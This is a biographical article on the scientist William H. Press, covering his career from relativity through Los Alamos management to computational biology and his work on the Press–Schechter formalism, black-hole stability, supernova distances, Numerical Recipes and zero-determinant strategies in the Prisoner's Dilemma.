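# William H. Press: astrophysicist, co-author of Numerical Recipes and presidential science adviser

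## Who is William H. Press, and how did he move between fields?

William H. Press (born May 23, 1948) is an American scientist who has worked as a theoretical physicist, an astrophysicist, a laboratory manager and a computational biologist. Astronomers know him for the Press–Schechter formalism, a 1974 method for predicting the number of collapsed objects of each mass, such as galaxies and galaxy clusters. He is more widely known among scientists and engineers as the senior author of *Numerical Recipes*, a series of textbooks on scientific computing. He has also advised the US government for decades, chiefly through JASON and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). JASON is an independent group of scientists who write technical studies for the government, many of them on defence. PCAST is a panel of mostly outside experts that reports to the president. Press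 is not related to the political commentator Bill Press.

The dates below come from the curriculum vitae that Press (2025) keeps on his website.

| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 1969 | A.B. in physics, Harvard College |
| 1972 | Ph.D. in physics, California Institute of Technology (Caltech) |
| 1972–73 | Research fellow in theoretical physics, Caltech |
| 1973–74 | Assistant professor of theoretical physics, Caltech |
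| 1974–76 | Assistant professor of physics, Princeton University |
| 1976–98 | Professor of astronomy and of physics, Harvard University |
| 1998–2004 | Deputy laboratory director for science and technology, Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| 2004–08 | Senior fellow, Los Alamos (emeritus since 2008) |
| 2007– | Professor of computer science and integrative biology, University of Texas at Austin |

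Press himself is the main source for the reasons behind these moves. His memoir, *More Than Curious*, appeared in 2023 under a Creative Commons licence, and *Bill Press' Home Page* points readers to a free electronic copy. World Scientific published its own edition in December 2024. The earlier *Oral history interview with William H. Press* (2020) covers four sessions with David Zierler for the American Institute of Physics. Both the memoir and the interview are Press's own accounts, which matters little for his student years but more for Los Alamos, where he was a senior manager during the events he describes.

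### From relativity to astrophysics

Press grew up in Pasadena, California. His father, the geophysicist Frank Press, directed Caltech's Seismological Laboratory from 1957 to 1965, and scientists visited the house, including Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter of the Richter scale. According to Goodstein (1983), in *Frank Press Oral History Interview*, Frank Press was science adviser to President Carter from 1977 to 1981 and then president of the National Academy of Sciences until 1993. William would also advise presidents and become an officer of the academy. He told Engelbart (2023), in *Bill Press of UT Austin Publishes a Memoir on his Storied Career*, that his parents put no pressure on him and that science seemed natural. He also repeated a friend's joke that his memoir must be about how he "succeeded despite having every advantage".

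As an undergraduate at Harvard, Press tried experimental work in Gerald Holton's high-pressure physics laboratory. According to his oral history, he discovered there an aptitude for applying abstract equations to physical reality. He then went to Caltech, interested in studying under the theorists Richard Feynman and Kip Thorne, and joined Thorne's group, which worked on the mathematics of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

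The subject itself probably explains much of the attraction. Relativity predicted black holes, but nobody had yet observed one, and astronomers, as Press remembered it, did not believe anything so exotic could exist. A student with his gift could therefore do a lot with equations alone. He told Engelbart he was part of "the first wave of theorists" on black holes, and that predicting what experimenters will later see is part of the fun of being a theorist. With Saul Teukolsky, later a professor at Cornell, he showed that rotating black holes are stable.

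In *Loving What You Do* (Riley, 2024), Press says Thorne also believed that you have not really discovered something until you can communicate it. Press connects this rule to his teaching and his work as an adviser.

After his doctorate, Press spent two more years at Caltech and two at Princeton, where he joined John Wheeler's relativity group and his interests moved toward astrophysics. In 1976, at 28, he took a tenured chair at Harvard. According to a biography from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2007), he was the university's youngest tenured professor at the time. He held separate appointments in physics and astronomy, and he founded the theoretical astrophysics effort within the Center for Astrophysics, a joint Harvard and Smithsonian institution. He chaired the astronomy department from 1982 to 1985. His doctoral students included Adam Riess, whose work on exploding stars led to a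 Nobel Prize. Press helped to calibrate those stars as distance markers.

This first change of field, from relativity to astrophysics, was gradual and took place within physics. The next was neither gradual nor within physics, but he had prepared for it, largely unintentionally, through government work. While holding his Harvard chair, he also served on government committees. He joined JASON in 1977 and chaired it from 1995 to 1998. He consulted for Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, from 1973 to 1993, and for Los Alamos from 1984 to 1990. By 1998 he had known the weapons laboratories as a visitor for twenty-five years.

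### Deputy director at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, is one of the laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons. In Press's time the University of California managed it for the Department of Energy. The country had stopped nuclear test explosions, so the laboratory had to use computer models and non-nuclear experiments to judge whether ageing warheads would still work, a programme called "stockpile stewardship". John Browne, a physicist who became director in November 1997, told the laboratory's staff magazine, *Reflections* (1999), that demonstrating this could be done was the laboratory's biggest technical challenge. By then the laboratory's new Blue Mountain supercomputer was running weapons codes on all 6,144 of its processors.

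Under those conditions the quality of the science was part of the weapons mission, which helps to explain why Browne wanted a Harvard theorist as a deputy. In the laboratory's own magazine, he counted Press's arrival among his personal high points of 1998. Praise from the director who appointed Press is weak evidence of how the appointment turned out, but it shows that Browne saw it as a gain in scientific strength.

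The laboratory's 2007 biography sets out what the job involved. At various times Press's responsibilities took in every side of managing an organization with more than 12,000 people and an annual budget of $2.0 billion, including relations with Congress and with neighbouring tribes. His direct charge was the scientific quality of the technical programmes. He had three main levers:

- **Money.** He decided how to distribute all of the laboratory's internal research funds, about $107 million in fiscal year 2004. That is only about a twentieth of the budget, but it was the part that the laboratory itself could steer.
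- **People.** He oversaw efforts to recruit and keep scientists, and in 2003 Los Alamos National Laboratory described the science deputy and the director as making the final decisions on postdoctoral appointments.
- **Review.** He set up and appointed more than 25 committees of outsiders to assess the laboratory's divisions.

He also managed Los Alamos's share of two joint projects. One was the Joint Genome Institute, in which Los Alamos and two other national laboratories combined their work on DNA sequencing. The other was the Spallation Neutron Source, a large accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes beams of neutrons for studying materials. Los Alamos's construction work on it cost about $200 million.

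The change that affected Press himself the longest was in biology. He was responsible for creating a Biosciences Division, which had more than 300 staff members by 2007, and he told Riley that biosciences at the laboratory tripled in size. He had no time for his own research, but he helped recruit the new biologists and went to all their job talks and seminars. In the oral history, he says those years also taught him about leadership, which his academic career had never done.

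### The Lee case, the fire and the hard drives

The weapons laboratories were already under scrutiny over security when Press arrived. In the autumn of 1998 Congress held hearings on the number of foreign visitors there, and Browne thought afterward that he had failed to convince the members that contact with foreign scientists was worthwhile. The Wen Ho Lee case followed the hearings.

The fullest independent account is Physics Today's *Browne Leaves Los Alamos Directorship, Perplexed but Resigned* (2003). Lee, a scientist at the laboratory, developed computer codes related to nuclear systems. Browne fired him in 1999 for moving massive amounts of classified data onto unclassified computers. Lee faced 59 felony counts and spent nine months in jail. The espionage case then collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling sensitive material. Browne said Lee had done the downloading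 in the early 1990s, but that it was still the worst security violation he had ever seen. Members of Congress nevertheless attacked the laboratory's management for lax security.

In May 2000 the Cerro Grande wildfire, which the National Park Service had started, forced an evacuation. Two computer hard drives belonging to a group of weapons scientists disappeared from a vault during the evacuation. They turned up behind a copying machine about six weeks later, and more criticism followed. Los Alamos National Laboratory was still announcing meetings for contractors on the Cerro Grande rehabilitation project in late May 2003.

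These events threatened the laboratory as an institution. Orr (2000) reported in the trade press that Congress had created the National Nuclear Security Administration within the Energy Department, partly in response to findings of muddled bureaucracy and a weak chain of command. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, whom Browne regarded as an ally, warned that Congress might go further and transfer the laboratories to the Defense Department. Orr also asked Browne whether the Lee affair had affected staffing, and how Los Alamos could attract top scientists under such strict security when private companies offered well-paid jobs. Recruitment was part of Press's job. The summary of his oral history describes the effect of the Lee case on the laboratory as an "existential crisis", which seems reasonable on this evidence.

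In 2002 two investigators, former police chiefs whom the laboratory had hired, alleged a "culture of theft" and put the losses at about $3 million in equipment. The laboratory fired them, and they accused management of a cover-up. Browne answered that an outside review had found about $2,800 in fraudulent purchase-card charges and no widespread abuse. But Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had lost confidence in him, and Browne resigned in January 2003. Joseph Salgado, whom Route Fifty's *Energy changes top management at Los Alamos* (2003) identifies as the principal deputy director, resigned with him. Press stayed on under Browne's successor, the retired vice admiral Pete Nanos, until June 2004.

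Press's part in these events is hard to judge from outside. *Physics Today* based its account largely on an interview with Browne, and Press does not appear in it. Press's memoir gives separate chapters to Wen Ho Lee, Cerro Grande, the hard drives, "The Fall" and Nanos. He is therefore the main source for what the senior managers said to one another and who argued for what, but he was there and had a stake in the outcome.

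### Why biology, and why Texas

Press told Engelbart that he came to realize he "needed to get out of management". He gave no reason, but six years of overseeing other people's research and a nearly continuous run of investigations may explain why. Astrophysics was the natural choice for someone with his record, but he had deliberately not kept up with it at Los Alamos. When he began to think about returning to university life, he found that, because of the job talks, he knew more about what was interesting in genomics than in astrophysics.

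He was 56 when he left the deputy's post, an age at which few people start again in a new science. He says it is possible because a scientist who changes fields brings "a kind of a dowry" of methods that are routine in the old field and little known in the new one. He thought this was especially true of computation. He brought statistics and algorithms, and genomics was producing large amounts of data that needed both.

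Press's move into biology took about three years, which he spent as a senior fellow at Los Alamos. His *Web Notes and Unpublished Papers*, which lists informal notes by date, is a partial record of the change. A note from August 2004, two months after he left management, covers a general method for computing difficult integrals by random sampling. In March 2005 he was writing about the statistics of association studies, which search for links between genes and traits. By the summer of 2006 he had moved on to reconstructing evolutionary trees and to a proposed way of reading DNA from the motion of single molecules. Some of the notes are unfinished, but their order supports his account that he moved into biology through statistics, before he had a biology post.

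The University of Texas at Austin hired Press in 2007. He had already served from 2003 to 2006 on the board of visitors of its institute for computational engineering and sciences, now the Oden Institute. He also knew several of the biologists, who let him spend his first few years as what he called "a kind of old graduate student in their labs". This was an unusual role for a member of the National Academy of Sciences, and his willingness to take it probably helped the move as much as the dowry did.

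Press told Engelbart that he has "a fairly short attention span in science", and he does not present his moves between fields as planned. He contrasted himself with Thorne and Riess, who each worked on one important problem for as long as it took and won Nobel Prizes. He said his own style meant he was never going to win one. In the oral history he calls himself a dilettante, yet he advises young scientists to master one discipline early, before they branch out. His own career fits that advice better than the label, since he had worked in physics and astronomy for more than twenty-five years before he left for Los Alamos.

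He is now 78 and still holds the Leslie Surginer professorship at Texas, where the Oden Institute listed him in 2026. The National Academy of Sciences lists him as its elected treasurer, in office since 2016. Its page is partly out of date, though, because it also lists him as a board member of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the government, and he left that board in 2021 according to his CV. The CV also lists him as a director of the Simons Foundation, which funds basic science, and since 2024 as chair of the scientific advisory board of its Flatiron Institute. His second term on PCAST ended in 2025. He has also kept up the informal notes, and at the end of December 2025 he was revising a set of computer routines for ranking candidates in elections.

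## What did he contribute to astrophysics?

Press did his best-known astrophysics in two short periods. At Caltech in 1973 and 1974, he worked with Saul Teukolsky on the stability of rotating black holes, and with Paul Schechter, then a graduate student there, on the masses of galaxies and clusters. At Harvard in the mid-1990s, he worked with Adam Riess and Robert Kirshner on measuring distances with exploding stars. His paper with Schechter has been the most widely used.

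### The Press–Schechter formalism

The early universe was almost uniform, but some regions were slightly denser than others. Gravity drew matter into these regions until they collapsed into halos, the clumps in which galaxies form. Following this process in detail takes a computer simulation with many particles. In *Formation of Galaxies and Clusters of Galaxies by Self-Similar Gravitational Condensation*, Press and Schechter (1974) found a way to estimate how many objects of each mass should exist, using only the statistics of the early differences in density.

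1. Call the fractional excess of density at any point δ. While δ is small, all fluctuations grow in the same proportion, so it is easy to extrapolate them to a later date. The real density will by then have departed from the extrapolation, but the extrapolated value still works as a label.
2. Choose a mass M, and average the density over spheres large enough to contain that mass. This smooths away everything smaller.
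3. The smoothed values of δ follow a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation is σ(M). Bigger spheres average over more bumps, so σ(M) falls as M rises.
4. Decide which regions have collapsed. For a perfect sphere the equations have an exact solution: the sphere expands more slowly than its surroundings, stops and falls in on itself. At that moment the extrapolated δ equals (3/20)(12π)^(2/3), or about 1.686. This is the threshold, δc.
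5. Find the share of the bell curve above the threshold, which is ½ erfc[δc/(√2 σ)]. The function erfc, the complementary error function, measures the area in the tail of a bell curve. Then double it, for reasons that come later.

The fraction of all matter in halos of mass M or more is therefore

F = erfc[δc/(√2 σ)].

| σ(M) | Threshold, in standard deviations | Fraction collapsed |
|---|---|---|
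| 1.686 | 1 | 32% |
| 0.843 | 2 | 4.6% |
| 0.562 | 3 | 0.27% |

Getting from this fraction to a count of halos takes one more step. The change in F between M and M + dM, multiplied by the mean matter density ρ, is the mass in halos of that size per unit volume. Dividing by M turns mass into number, so dn/dM = (ρ/M)|dF/dM|. The derivative of erfc(x) is −(2/√π) exp(−x²), which gives

dn/dM = √(2/π) (ρ/M²) (δc/σ) |d ln σ/d ln M| exp(−δc²/2σ²).

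The exponential explains why massive clusters are rare. It also makes their number very sensitive to the size of the original fluctuations. If σ were 10% larger everywhere, the fraction in the first row of the table would rise only from 32% to 36%, but the fraction in the last row would more than double. Astronomers therefore count these clusters to measure how lumpy the universe is.

### What was in the 1974 paper

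Press and Schechter originally treated matter as a cold "gas" of point masses in an expanding universe, where the only large-scale irregularity came from the randomness of the points' positions. They deliberately assumed no initial pattern of fluctuations, whereas cosmologists today trace the fluctuations to the very early universe, where quantum effects probably produced them. In their model, points clump together, the clumps act as the points for the next round, and the distribution of masses keeps its shape while it moves to larger masses. If the positions are independent, σ falls as 1/√M. The number of objects then follows M^(−3/2) up to a cutoff, and the cutoff mass grows as the square of the universe's expansion.

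They also put the threshold at about 1, not 1.686. They counted a lump as bound from the time it stopped expanding, and they dropped a numerical factor that seemed unimportant at this level of accuracy.

Their main test was a pair of simulations with 1,000 bodies each, very few by present standards. When the bodies started at random positions, the typical clump grew as predicted. When they started in a more orderly arrangement, growth was slower at first but sped up to about the same rate, which Press and Schechter called startling. The cosmologist James Peebles pointed out an error in their theory of the orderly case before publication. The error did not affect the random case, and they thanked him in a note added in proof.

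The formula also fitted the brightness distribution of galaxies in the Coma cluster, including the sharp cutoff at the bright end. But the model needed clumps of at least 30 million solar masses to exist when the universe first became transparent, and Press and Schechter had only speculative ideas about how these formed. They described the paper as "more a prospectus for future work" than a finished report, which seems fair. Cosmologists later dropped the seed clumps but kept the counting argument, which works for any σ(M).

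### The factor of two and later corrections

The doubling was the weakest step. Half of a bell curve lies below its mean, so without the doubling the calculation could never put more than half of all matter into halos, however large σ became. Press and Schechter argued that matter from underdense regions eventually falls onto neighbouring lumps. In an appendix they worked out the case of a dense sphere inside an equally underdense shell. If the universe has size R₁ when the lump condenses and R later, the lump's mass grows by a factor of 2/(1 + R₁/R). This factor is 1 when the lump forms, rises to only 1.5 by the time the universe has tripled in size, and slowly approaches 2. The argument is therefore poor for the newest and largest objects, and it relies on a uniform shell that real lumps don't have around them.

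Richard Bond and colleagues gave a better reason in 1991. The original calculation misses any point that is below the threshold when smoothed on mass M but above it when smoothed on some larger mass. Such a point lies inside a bigger halo and ought to count. To include these points, Bond's group considered how the smoothed density at a point changes as the smoothing sphere shrinks from an enormous size. The density starts near zero and follows a random walk, and the point belongs to the halo whose mass corresponds to the first crossing of the threshold. After crossing, a walk is as likely to go down as up. So for every walk that ends above the threshold, another has crossed it and ended below, and the total that have crossed is exactly twice the number that end above. The factor of two was right, but accretion was not the reason for it. The factor is exact only for one special kind of smoothing,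 which makes the steps of the walk independent, and is approximate for ordinary spheres.

In *The evolution of groups of galaxies in the Press-Schechter formalism*, also published in 1991, Bower extended the theory to regions that later become clusters of a given mass, and calculated what groups they contained at earlier times. Cosmologists can use such calculations to construct family trees of merging halos without running a simulation. Many models of galaxy formation start from these trees.

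Larger simulations showed that the formula has roughly the right shape but predicts too many halos of modest mass and too few of the rarest, most massive ones. In 1999 Ravi Sheth and Giuseppe Tormen proposed a correction. Collapsing regions are closer to ellipsoids than to spheres, and the pull of their surroundings distorts small ones more, so these need a higher density to collapse. Writing ν for δc/σ, Sheth and Tormen replaced the factor √(2/π) ν exp(−ν²/2) in the mass function with

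A √(2a/π) [1 + (aν²)^(−p)] ν exp(−aν²/2),

where A is about 0.322, a about 0.707 and p 0.3, values that they chose to match simulations. At ν = 1 this gives about a third fewer halos than the 1974 formula. At ν = 3 it gives about 60% more, and at ν = 4 about four times as many. It has errors of its own: the Bolshoi simulation of 2010 produced fewer halos at very early times than Sheth and Tormen's formula predicts.

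For precise work, cosmologists now generally use mass functions fitted to large simulations. They still use the Press–Schechter formula for quick estimates and for cases that few simulations cover, such as the first galaxies, or black holes that may have formed in the universe's first moments.

### Are rotating black holes stable?

In 1963 Roy Kerr found the solution of Einstein's equations that describes a rotating black hole. It depends only on the hole's mass M and its spin a, which ranges from zero to M in the units relativists use. A decade later, nobody knew whether such a hole would settle down again after a slight disturbance. This mattered to astronomers because collapsing stars should leave holes that spin fast. If Kerr's solution were unstable, it could not be the end point of the collapse.

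In *Perturbations of a Rotating Black Hole. II* (1973), Press and Teukolsky examined whether a rotating black hole is stable. The paper, included in full in Teukolsky's doctoral thesis, *Perturbations of a Rotating Black Hole* (1974), lists what an unstable hole might do. It might shed spin in a burst of gravitational waves, turn into some unknown kind of hole, or become lopsided, as a fast-spinning ball of fluid does. At worst, it might expose the singularity at its centre. Instability might also produce a detectable signal. A small object of mass m that falls into a hole of mass M normally turns only about m/M of its mass into gravitational waves, but if infalling matter kept pushing the hole past the limit of stability, nearly all of that matter's mass could come out as waves.

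Teukolsky had just made the calculation feasible by describing the disturbance with a single equation that splits into two ordinary differential equations, one for angle and one for radius. Each mode of vibration has an angular pattern, labelled by whole numbers ℓ and m, and varies in time as exp(−iωt), where the frequency ω is a complex number. The vibration dies away if the imaginary part of ω is negative, but if it is positive, the vibration grows exponentially and the hole is unstable.

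Press and Teukolsky searched only the real frequencies for signs of instability, because searching every complex frequency would have been laborious. Physicists already knew that non-rotating holes are stable. As the spin increases from zero, the frequencies should shift continuously, so a mode can become unstable only by passing through a real frequency. For each real frequency, they started with a wave going into the hole at the horizon, integrated outward by a numerical method devised for the purpose, and calculated how much incoming wave from far away the solution required. If the amount was ever zero, the hole could vibrate on its own without dying down, which would mark the onset of an instability.

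The answer was never zero for any of the twelve patterns with ℓ = 2 or 3, or for the higher ones they spot-checked. The results changed smoothly with spin, even close to the maximum.

They did not claim a proof. Their paper describes "an unsuccessful search for instabilities", although they thought the essential evidence was clear. They had sampled a finite number of patterns, frequencies and spins, and called the continuity of the frequencies virtually certain but not rigorously proved. The equations also held only for very small disturbances. Even if no single mode grows, a combination of infinitely many modes might not die away. In *Recent Work on Kerr Stability and Superradiant Wave Scattering*, Press (1974) called the test "a stopgap measure" until someone settled the matter analytically.

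Figures in the same short report show why a proof was hard. A wave can bounce off a rotating hole with more energy than it brought, taking the difference from the hole's rotation. The gain reaches about 140% for gravitational waves but only a few per cent for electromagnetic waves. A mirror around the hole would send the wave back again and again, making it grow without limit. Press and Teukolsky had named this arrangement the "black-hole bomb". Without a mirror the amplified wave escapes, but close to the hole the wave's energy can count as negative, so conservation of energy does not by itself rule out growth.

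Press and Teukolsky's work on the stability of rotating black holes stood in for a proof for sixteen years, until Bernard Whiting proved in 1989 that no exponentially growing modes exist at any spin below the maximum. More than fifty years after their work, Häfner, Hintz and Vasy (2025), in *Linear stability of Kerr black holes in the full subextremal range*, proved stability over the same range of spins for the linearized equations, the kind Press and Teukolsky used. The full Einstein equations are harder because the disturbance alters the spacetime it travels through and leaves a hole with a slightly different mass and spin. Sergiu Klainerman, Jérémie Szeftel, Elena Giorgi and Dawei Shen have proved stability under the full equations for slowly rotating holes.

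Two proofs in 2026 extended the stability result for rotating black holes to every spin below the maximum. In June, Hintz's *Nonlinear stability of subextremal Kerr black holes* proved it for disturbances that, far from the hole, follow a finite series of powers and logarithms of the distance, plus a rapidly shrinking remainder. In September, Szeftel's *Kerr stability in the full subextremal range* removed that restriction and required only that the disturbance fall off slightly faster than the distance to the power −3/2. Hintz's proof still covers some cases that Szeftel's does not, because its series can fall off more slowly. Teukolsky's equation is central to Szeftel's proof, while Hintz needs it only to rule out growing modes.

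The 1973 numerical result was therefore correct for every spin below the maximum. At exactly the maximum spin, mathematicians have since found slower growth on the horizon, which a search for exponential growth would not have detected.

Press told Engelbart that this was his biggest contribution in the early days of black-hole theory, but that it is "now completely lost in history". He said that astronomers have images of black holes and no longer need a theorist to tell them that black holes exist. That is a reasonable description of astronomy, but the images cannot show that Einstein's equations make black holes stable, and mathematicians kept working on that question until this year.

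### Measuring distance with supernovae

Type Ia supernovae are exploding stars that reach about a billion times the Sun's brightness. An astronomer who knows how bright one really is can work out its distance from how bright it looks. By the early 1990s astronomers knew that they are not all equally bright. In 1993 Mark Phillips measured how much they dim in the fifteen days after their peak and showed that the brighter ones fade more slowly.

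Riess, Press and Kirshner, in *Using SN Ia Light Curve Shapes to Measure The Hubble Constant*, used the whole light curve, the record of brightness over time, instead of a single interval. In its simplest form their model is

observed brightness = T(t) + μ₀ + μ₁R(t) + noise.

All the quantities are in magnitudes, astronomers' logarithmic brightness scale. T(t) is the light curve of a normal supernova, and μ₀ measures the distance. R(t) is a correction curve that changes the shape, and μ₁ is the amount of it to add, which also gives the difference in true brightness between the supernova and a normal one. The three researchers determined R(t) from a training set of eight supernovae with distances from other methods. For any new supernova, they then adjusted μ₀, μ₁ and the date of the peak until the model fitted best. The fitting method came from a 1992 paper by George Rybicki and Press, and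 it gave an error estimate for each distance.

They tested the shape correction on thirteen other supernovae. When they assumed all were equally bright, the scatter around the expected relation between distance and speed of recession was 0.50 magnitudes, or about 25% in distance. The correction reduced it to 0.21 magnitudes, or about 10%.

The correction also raised their estimate of the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe, from 53 ± 11 to 67 ± 7 kilometres per second per megaparsec. About half of the increase came from one supernova, seen in 1972, that the team used to calibrate all the others. Its light curve implied it was 0.24 magnitudes brighter than normal, so the others were intrinsically dimmer, and therefore closer, than the team would otherwise have assumed.

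Mario Hamuy and collaborators had independently developed a similar method and obtained 62–67. Riess and colleagues found the agreement reassuring, but it is only a partial check because the two groups shared seven of the thirteen supernovae and used the same supernova to set the scale. Hamuy's group had also supplied ten of the thirteen light curves before publishing them.

The method did not yet correct for dust in the supernovae's own galaxies, which dims their light and can make them seem farther away. Dust also reddens light, so observations through several colour filters can separate its effect from that of distance. Riess made a multicolour version of the method his thesis. In a recollection hosted by STScI, the institute that runs the Hubble Space Telescope's science programme, he credits Press with "incredible talents and wisdom in the area of data analysis".

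The smaller scatter mattered in 1998, when two teams used distant supernovae to measure how the expansion of the universe had changed over time. Riess led the analysis for the team headed by Brian Schmidt. Its distant supernovae were 10–15% farther away than they would have been without acceleration, a difference of about 0.25 magnitudes. With ten supernovae and a scatter of 0.50, the uncertainty in the average is about 0.16 magnitudes, so the difference could easily be chance. With a scatter of 0.21, the uncertainty is about 0.07, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The expansion was speeding up, which surprised even the discoverers, according to the Nobel citation that the Associated Press (2011) excerpted.

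Press was not an author of the 1998 paper, and the discovery did not depend on his method alone. Schmidt's team also analysed its data with a method based on Phillips's decline rate, and the rival team under Saul Perlmutter had its own way of correcting for shape. All these analyses pointed to acceleration. Riess acknowledged Press's contribution in *My path to the accelerating Universe* (2013), the published version of his Nobel lecture, where the first reference is to Rybicki and Press.

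### The Nobel prizes of his adviser and his student

Perlmutter received half of the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Schmidt and Riess shared the other half, as PBS reported in *Physicists awarded Nobel for using supernova to map the universe*. Kip Thorne, Press's doctoral adviser, shared the 2017 prize for the detection of gravitational waves. Press is one of the few scientists whose adviser and student both won a Nobel Prize but who did not win one themselves. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who studied under Max Born and advised Willis Lamb, was another.

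Press attributes this to his short attention span in science, which he told Engelbart "has advantages" because it let him change fields a couple of times. The dates are consistent with his explanation. Thorne spent decades on gravitational waves after Press had moved on from relativity, and Press left Harvard for Los Alamos in 1998, the year of the supernova discovery.

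## How did Numerical Recipes come about, and what did he do with computation afterwards?

Press wrote *Numerical Recipes* with Saul Teukolsky, William Vetterling and Brian Flannery, and Cambridge University Press published it in 1986. He and Teukolsky had already needed numerical methods for their work on rotating black holes. All four were physicists or engineers rather than numerical analysts, the mathematicians who specialize in the accuracy and speed of computer methods. They emphasized this in the book because it meant they shared their readers' aims and impatience.

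The first edition printed its programs in Fortran and Pascal. Versions in C (1988) and BASIC (1991) followed, then a second edition in C and Fortran 77 in 1992. The magazine *Computers in Physics* ran a *Numerical Recipes* column from 1988 to 1992. Press and Teukolsky (1997) recalled in *Numerical Recipes: Does This Paradigm Have a Future?* that they stopped the column when the second edition came out, intending only to take a break. A Fortran 90 volume came out in 1996 and a C++ version in 2002. The third edition (2007), also in C++, is the latest. It has more than 400 routines, over 100 of them new, and a chapter on classification and inference that covers some machine learning methods.

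In February 2007, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported more than 350,000 hardcover copies in print, and a later profile from the Oden Institute gives more than 400,000. But in a passage of his memoir that a reader posted under the title *Anecdotal Fortran... :-)*, Press says that the Fortran 90 volume "flopped". It sold ten thousand copies in five years and twenty in 2020, though he thinks it contains some of his best code.

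### What is inside the black box

In the preface to the first edition of *Numerical Recipes*, Press and his three co-authors said they "firmly reject" the idea that efficient methods must be so complex that scientists can only use them as black boxes, programs whose users see the inputs and outputs but not how they work. They wanted scientists to understand the methods, so for each one they explained the idea informally, usually without a rigorous proof, and then printed a working program short enough to read.

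The routine for the Runge–Kutta method, a standard way of solving differential equations in small steps, is a good example. Suppose a quantity y changes at a rate f(x, y), and its value at x is known. To find its value a step h later, the routine estimates the change four times:

- k₁ = h f(x, y)
- k₂ = h f(x + h/2, y + k₁/2)
- k₃ = h f(x + h/2, y + k₂/2)
- k₄ = h f(x + h, y + k₃)

It then adds a weighted average, (k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄)/6, to y. The first estimate uses the slope at the start of the step, the next two use slopes near the middle, and the last uses a slope near the end.

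For the equation dy/dx = y, with y = 1 at x = 0, the exact answer at x = 1 is e, about 2.7183. Following the starting slope all the way gives 2. A single Runge–Kutta step of h = 1 combines slope estimates of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 2.75 to give 2.7083, which is within 0.4% of the exact answer. Two steps of half the size give 2.7173, with about a tenth of the error.

The same few lines can also fail badly. If dy/dx = −1000y, the true solution shrinks about 22,000-fold over a step of 0.01, but the formula multiplies y by 291, so after a few steps the answer is enormous. Someone who doesn't know how the routine works may look for the error in the physics instead of suspecting that the step is too long.

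But this example also supports the opposing view that scientists should call well-tested libraries and leave the internals alone. A specialist can write a solver that detects the problem and shortens the step or changes the method, so that thousands of users never need to learn about it. Computing has mostly gone this way since 1986. Specialists produced LAPACK, a library for matrix calculations, and companies sold environments such as MATLAB, in which solving a set of equations takes one line. Press gives a similar explanation for the failure of the Fortran 90 book, which taught programmers to think in operations on whole arrays. Passing messages between separate processors succeeded instead, because a few experts wrote libraries that hid most of the details.

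Still, users of a library have to judge for themselves whether they have the right equation and whether their data meet a method's assumptions. The case for knowing how the library works inside is strongest for people doing something new, for which no one has tested it.

### The critics

Numerical analysts were the book's harshest critics. According to *Reviews of Numerical Recipes*, a page kept by the Swedish computer club Lysator, a long list of critical reviews of the first edition circulated on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The main complaint was that covering so many subjects in one volume, with a printed program for each, favoured short, older algorithms over longer ones that were more accurate or more stable. Critics also said that the book did not warn readers enough about where its routines fail.

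Some complaints were about plain errors. One Usenet critic, who had refereed work on random number algorithms for 25 years, recalled that a generator in the first edition failed a simple test on a sample of 200. Press and his co-authors replaced their generators in the second edition and offered $1,000 to the first reader who could find a statistical test that the best new one failed in a non-trivial way. The second edition was better received, but according to Lysator's page, it is hard to know whether the book had improved or the reviewers had different standards. Pavel Holoborodko, who writes numerical software, found that the third edition's Bessel functions, which often appear in wave problems, still had a loss of precision from earlier editions.

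Programmers objected more to the code's style and the licence. Much of the C and C++ code still looked like the Fortran it came from. A review from ACCU (2014), an association of programmers, calls the book a great resource for getting something working quickly but its licensing "fairly draconian". Buyers had to type in the programs themselves or pay extra for them, and they needed a further licence to distribute anything they compiled from the code. An earlier ACCU review, *Numerical Recipes in C++*, put the true cost at about £90 for a Windows user and £120 for a Linux user. The restrictions helped motivate the GNU Scientific Library, a free alternative.

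In their 1997 article, Press and Teukolsky wrote that the book occupied an "educational niche". Its readers fell between the numerical analysts and the larger number of scientists who relied on environments such as MATLAB. Writing for this audience is a fair defence of simple methods, which are easier to learn from, but it doesn't excuse inaccurate routines, because readers who are still learning a method are poorly placed to spot them. The authors said that many bug reports came from people who were using old versions or misusing the routines.

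The licence fits the book's philosophy better than its critics allowed. Press and his co-authors state that copyright covers their code but not the ideas in it, so a reader who understands a method and writes a new program for it owns that program. But many people wanted the code more than the explanation. The official Numerical Recipes website still sells code licences but now lets anyone read the third edition free, with reminders to subscribe.

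### A thousand crashes

Press's best-known work after he moved to Texas began with a program he wrote over the holidays at the end of 2011. He wanted to know why certain simple strategies do so well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that biologists and social scientists use to study cooperation. He told the story in a 2021 essay for the review Inference.

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Repetition changes the problem because players can respond to earlier moves. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments for the repeated game. Tit for tat won, a strategy that cooperates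 first and then copies the opponent's last move.

In tit for tat, a player's move depends only on the previous round. Any strategy of this kind consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round, so pairs of such strategies form an eight-dimensional space. Press's program searched this space for pairs that neither player could improve on alone. It crashed, and when he ran it a thousand times from different starting points, it crashed every time on the same four-dimensional surface. The program was written on the assumption that a player who changes strategy will change his own score, which was false on that surface.

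A more robust black box might have skipped these points without reporting them. Press could trace the fault because he had written the program, but he could not explain it. He emailed the mathematical physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later.

### How one player can control the scores

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. They wrote each average score as a ratio of determinants, which are numbers calculated from square tables. One column of each table depends only on the first player's strategy. If she makes that column match a chosen combination of the payoffs, the determinant is zero, so the same combination of the average scores must also be zero. They called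 such strategies zero-determinant strategies.

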